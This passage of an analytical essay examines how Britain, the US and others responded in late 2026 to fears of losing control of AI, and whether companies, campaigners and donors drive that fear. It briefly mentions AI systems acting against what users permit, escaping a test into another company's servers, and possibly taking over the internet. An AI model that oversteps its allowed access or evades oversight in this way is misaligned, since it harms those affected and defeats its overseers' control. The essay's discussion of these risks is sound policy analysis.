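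"Knew" is another word normally used for people, but his point holds without it. A system can contain an accurate description of what its users permit and still do something they don't permit in pursuit of a goal. In that case, explaining the rules more clearly will not solve the problem. Wiener and Arthur Samuel had much the same argument in 1960.

Moody is right that the word "rogue" invites people to imagine a motive for which there is no evidence. But in this case it did not shift blame away from the companies. After holding a hearing on "rogue AI", Hawley wanted to prosecute developers.

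### London

The British government accepted the fear much more openly. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the country needed "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had given him a seat in cabinet. Narayan also said he shared people's anxiety about their jobs, and promised that the government would never leave working people to bear the burden of the change.

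He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that laws are of little use without experts to enforce them. His example was the factory inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1833 with four inspectors because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little. The comparison makes the government's AI Security Institute look more powerful than it is, because the inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas ministers were still asking AI companies to cooperate with the institute in November.

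Burnham made his own statement to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He had also received a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, as I. J. Good had imagined in 1965. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

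The directors gave two reasons. The first was that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. The second was that companies already use AI heavily to develop AI. One of their figures, reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), is that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This is evidence that OpenAI relies on its agents, but it doesn't show how much they sped up research, because it measures how much they were used and not what they discovered.

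De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted their uncertainty but spoke more firmly, saying the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

He told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. He may have been describing attention to AI in Westminster and the news more than among voters. In the United States, where the September warnings began, hardly anyone that month named technology unprompted as the country's biggest problem.

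The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals.

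Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing the most capable models, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

By the three tests of motive, the first guardrail and the institute's work on it are clear responses to the fear of losing control. The fear that people will misuse AI can also explain most of the rest. A cyberattack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. The only legislation in his statement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would toughen rules for services such as energy and water and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The government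 introduced that bill in November 2025, long before the incident at OpenAI, so it also fails the test of timing.

In July 2024, Keir Starmer's government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Burnham's statement does not include such legislation.

King Charles lent the subject some prestige. In September he urged technology executives to keep AI under human control, according to Euronews' *King Charles urges tech bosses to keep AI under human control* (2026). He brought them together again on 4 December to present ten principles, which companies, officials and academics had worked out in confidential talks, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Under the principles, humans must always be in control because the "stakes are ultimate", and AI should expand opportunities for "fulfilling work". The principles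 therefore address both fears, but they aren't binding, because a British king has no power to make law and the Ditchley Foundation, which published them, is a charity.

### Which responses were binding?

There were fewer signs of new policy outside London and Washington. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries in September to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place "before it is too late", but he can't compel them. The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, on a date lawmakers had set two years earlier. By late November an EU envoy was instead warning that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, according to The Straits Times. In the American debate, people cited China mostly as a reason not to slow down.

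| Place | Response, August to December 2026 | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Security review of advanced models before release | No, voluntary |
| United States | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | No, voluntary |
| United States | Bills on shutdown, liability and a ban on superintelligence | No, none is law |
| Britain | £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | No, it commits public money |
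| Britain | Cabinet committee on AI | No, it organises ministers |
| Britain | Four guardrails and the planned Manchester Compact | No, still a proposal |
| Britain | Ten principles presented by King Charles | No |
| UN | Türk's appeal for guarantees | No |

Britain still gives its AI Security Institute far more money than the United States gives its counterpart. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

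Britain can also be bold more easily because the companies that would have to slow down are mostly American. American investors and workers would bear most of the cost, and the United States is the country that fears losing its lead to China. For the same reason, Britain can achieve little alone. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and a compact without them would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers are.

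Legislation may still follow. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Democrats will control the Senate from January. But the G20's leaders do not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months was right, AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027 at the latest.

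## Do AI companies and campaigners create the fear?

AI companies and campaigners have spread the fear that AI will escape human control, and they have influenced which laws politicians consider, but they did not create the fear. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good warned of it before there was an AI industry to promote, and 44% of Americans were already worried in 2015. Critics still have good reasons to ask who benefits from the fear. Some think people panic about every new technology. Others think warnings help companies sell their products, or that rich donors paid to make extinction a political issue. Critics also commonly complain that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing.

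### A panic about every new technology

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared these children to alcoholics. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben uses this case to show how closely worries about radio resemble recent ones about smartphones.

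In Orben's account, when a new technology becomes popular, people start to worry about its effects, usually on children. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry and ask scientists to investigate. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory of how such technologies affect people. Before they can give a clear answer, a newer technology arrives and the cycle begins again. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring about legal restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on television and video games.

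The fear of losing jobs to machines fits this pattern fairly well. It returned with the assembly line, the computer and the microchip, and faded each time. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023), the Center for Data Innovation used the pattern to argue that politicians should pause rules aimed at generative AI, because fear declines as people get used to a technology. The center belongs to a think tank that takes donations from technology companies, so people who dismiss the fear can have a financial interest too.

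If the cycle explained the fear of AI, news coverage and public opinion should have become more negative together after ChatGPT's release, then calmed down. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for that negative turn in the Netherlands. They surveyed the same people repeatedly and used software to rate the tone of 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. The Dutch quickly learned what ChatGPT was, but the researchers found no clear sign of a panic in the news or the surveys. People who had seen more coverage did not end up with different views of ChatGPT's effect on society. The study covers one country and one chatbot, so it provides little evidence about fear of superintelligence.

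Americans have not calmed down either. General concern has stayed level since 2023, and workers' fear for their own jobs reached a record in August 2026. Concern about AI has risen among Americans under 30, even though most of them use chatbots and familiarity should have reassured them. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* finds that personal experience of a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts young people.

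If the fear fades, that will not prove it was mistaken. According to Orben, a panic usually ends because something newer catches people's attention, not because anyone has shown that the old technology was harmless. She thinks someone will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful, and she warns that by the time the harm is obvious, the technology may be too well established to control. She therefore wants governments to act early and correct their rules as they learn more, which is nearly the opposite of what the Center for Data Innovation concluded from the same history.

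### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. LeCun (2023) praised the essay and defined criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and draws on its promoters' hype. If a salesman claims that a program will transform every office, a critic who warns that it will destroy every office job has accepted the salesman's view of what it can do, and neither has checked whether that view is correct. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe.

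Vinsel mainly blamed academics and other critics. In a later essay, discussed in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that they study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, instead of the technologies that are hurting people now. Others blamed the companies. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* argues that belief in superintelligence leads to regulation that suits the industry, and that this is why Sam Altman promoted the idea when politicians began to discuss rules.

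In October 2023 two prominent researchers made a similar charge. Andrew Ng said that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. LeCun was not a neutral judge, because his employer, Meta, gave its models away and stood to lose from a licensing system.

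Strict rules can help the companies they apply to. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend all of its revenue. The French developer Mistral raised a related objection in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), warning of the risk that "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

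AI companies may have wanted laws that would keep out competitors, but the laws that followed do not look like the result of such a plan. The main duties in the Californian and New York laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they fall on established companies rather than start-ups. The EU exempted open-source models from some of its rules.

The idea that warnings work as advertising is harder to rule out, because the same words can both warn and advertise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a record of what company leaders have said about extreme risks, notes that Amodei compares powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That phrase may suggest a threat to an official and a valuable product to an investor. But some warnings are older than the products. For example, the warning from Altman that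 Senator Blumenthal read out in 2023 dates from February 2015, ten months before Altman and others founded OpenAI.

### What the companies and their staff did

A company's actions are better evidence of whether its warnings about AI are sincere than its statements are. If it issued the warnings only to advertise, one would expect it to resist any rule that would cost it money, and its employees to have no reason to give up their own money.

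Companies have resisted several such rules. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic also publicly opposed the bill and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. This account omits that, after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

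Anthropic's draft of a federal law is a more revealing case. Politico obtained the confidential text in October 2026, a month after the company publicly asked for a law letting the government block unsafe models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster on the scale set in California's SB 53, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Independent evaluators would test the models, but developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

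*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety campaigners complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody opens a negotiation with an ideal bill, but thought these terms would be unacceptable even as a compromise.

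The draft fits a company that wants light rules better than one that wants to shut out competitors, since making it hard for the government to block models would help every developer. It could also come from people who sincerely fear AI but would rather the government not stop their next release.

The researchers who resigned are the strongest evidence against the advertising theory. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Hinton and Coxon also gave up well-paid jobs. People who leave are not trying to raise their former employer's sales, though they may gain attention or a post at a charity, and they may be wrong.

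Some resignations are weaker evidence than others. Daily AI Bites' *Anthropic drops safety promise* treats the departure of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, as a whistleblower's warning, and quotes his line "The world is in peril." In the next sentence of his letter, Sharma wrote that the peril came from a whole series of connected crises, not just from AI.

### The statement against Anthropic

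On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the 2023 extinction statement, published a second statement criticising Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the first. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that people might lose control of such systems or that power might end up with too few people. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

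*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the charity's supporting charges against Anthropic. The charity says the company presented self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage while warning everyone else about it. It also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills and, in February, dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous.

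Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". In a passage that Lansing quotes, the company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety in the lead. If every developer reasons that powerful AI is coming anyway, together they will ensure that it does. The bet makes sense only if Anthropic improves other companies' safety more than it speeds them up. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how it could fail. A company loosens its commitments to keep up, which speeds up AI development and gives the next company a reason to loosen its own.

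More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They disagree about the danger. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Steven Pinker has argued that a machine need not have any drive to dominate. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. People can sign because they think the danger is real and Anthropic is reckless, or because they think the danger is invented and the warnings are a sales technique. Some signatories run technology companies and may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers.

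The statement is therefore good evidence that many well-informed people distrust Anthropic's motives, but weak evidence that the company invented the fear. The statement's organisers believe in the danger and accuse Anthropic of not acting on it. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised in such a sale. Its warnings evidently had not put investors off, though that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them.

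### Donors and advisers

Journalists have documented a network of donors and advisers who helped bring the fear of human extinction from AI into politics. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Critics told Bordelon that the network pushed aside other worries about AI and could benefit leading AI companies. Horizon denied choosing people for their views on extreme risks.

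Two months later, Bordelon reported that the research organisation RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological security. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, received cryptocurrency worth about $660 million from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

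This helps to explain why governments suddenly had detailed proposals for a danger that few voters mentioned. By 2023, unlike in 2014, an alarmed official could turn to specialists who had spent years working on such proposals, mostly with donors' money.

The money explains the timing less well. Musk was already funding research through the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but governments did very little for the next eight years and reacted after ChatGPT had shown what the technology could do. The network also has well-funded opponents. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others set up a campaign group with more than $100 million to support politicians who favour light regulation. If money decided the matter, Congress would be hearing at least as much from people who are not afraid.

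### Does extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged people to concentrate on the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, rather than on the end of humanity. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, made the same argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. Some of the experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had made the argument before ChatGPT. The argument is mainly about the effect of the fear, but it also suggests a motive for encouraging it, because a company accused of using biased software might prefer to discuss the distant future.

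*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes, for example by how likely AI was to cause them.

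The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned 69 tests across the three experiments, and about three of those would look significant by chance alone. When they adjusted for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

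The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both things at once, but weaker evidence about politics. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. A parliament has limited time, and a minister who spends a week on a summit about losing control has one week less for biased hiring software. The trade unions that complained about the Bletchley summit were worried about this kind of distraction, which a survey of the public can't detect.

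### Why the origin does not settle the question

Whether a fear is justified depends on the danger itself, not on whether the people spreading the fear benefit from it. Smoke alarm sellers benefit when people are afraid of fire, but fire is a real danger. Preston had no commercial interest in radios and was probably wrong about them. In the 1950s, cancer charities with money to spend correctly warned people about smoking, while tobacco companies with far more money denied the danger.

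The danger also doesn't have to be likely to deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Passengers will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving late, but an airline with the same chance of crashing on every flight would have to stop flying. So even if a company exaggerates the risk of extinction, people can't safely dismiss that risk unless it is actually extremely small.

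Motives matter most when the public cannot check a claim. AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their best systems behave, and METR could investigate only one of the incidents that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI. Until outsiders can check more, it is reasonable to trust a company's claims least when they help the company and most when they hurt it. For example, a boast that a future model will be dangerously clever may attract investors, so it deserves less trust than an admission that existing software broke out of a test and into another company's servers, which invites lawsuits and stricter laws.
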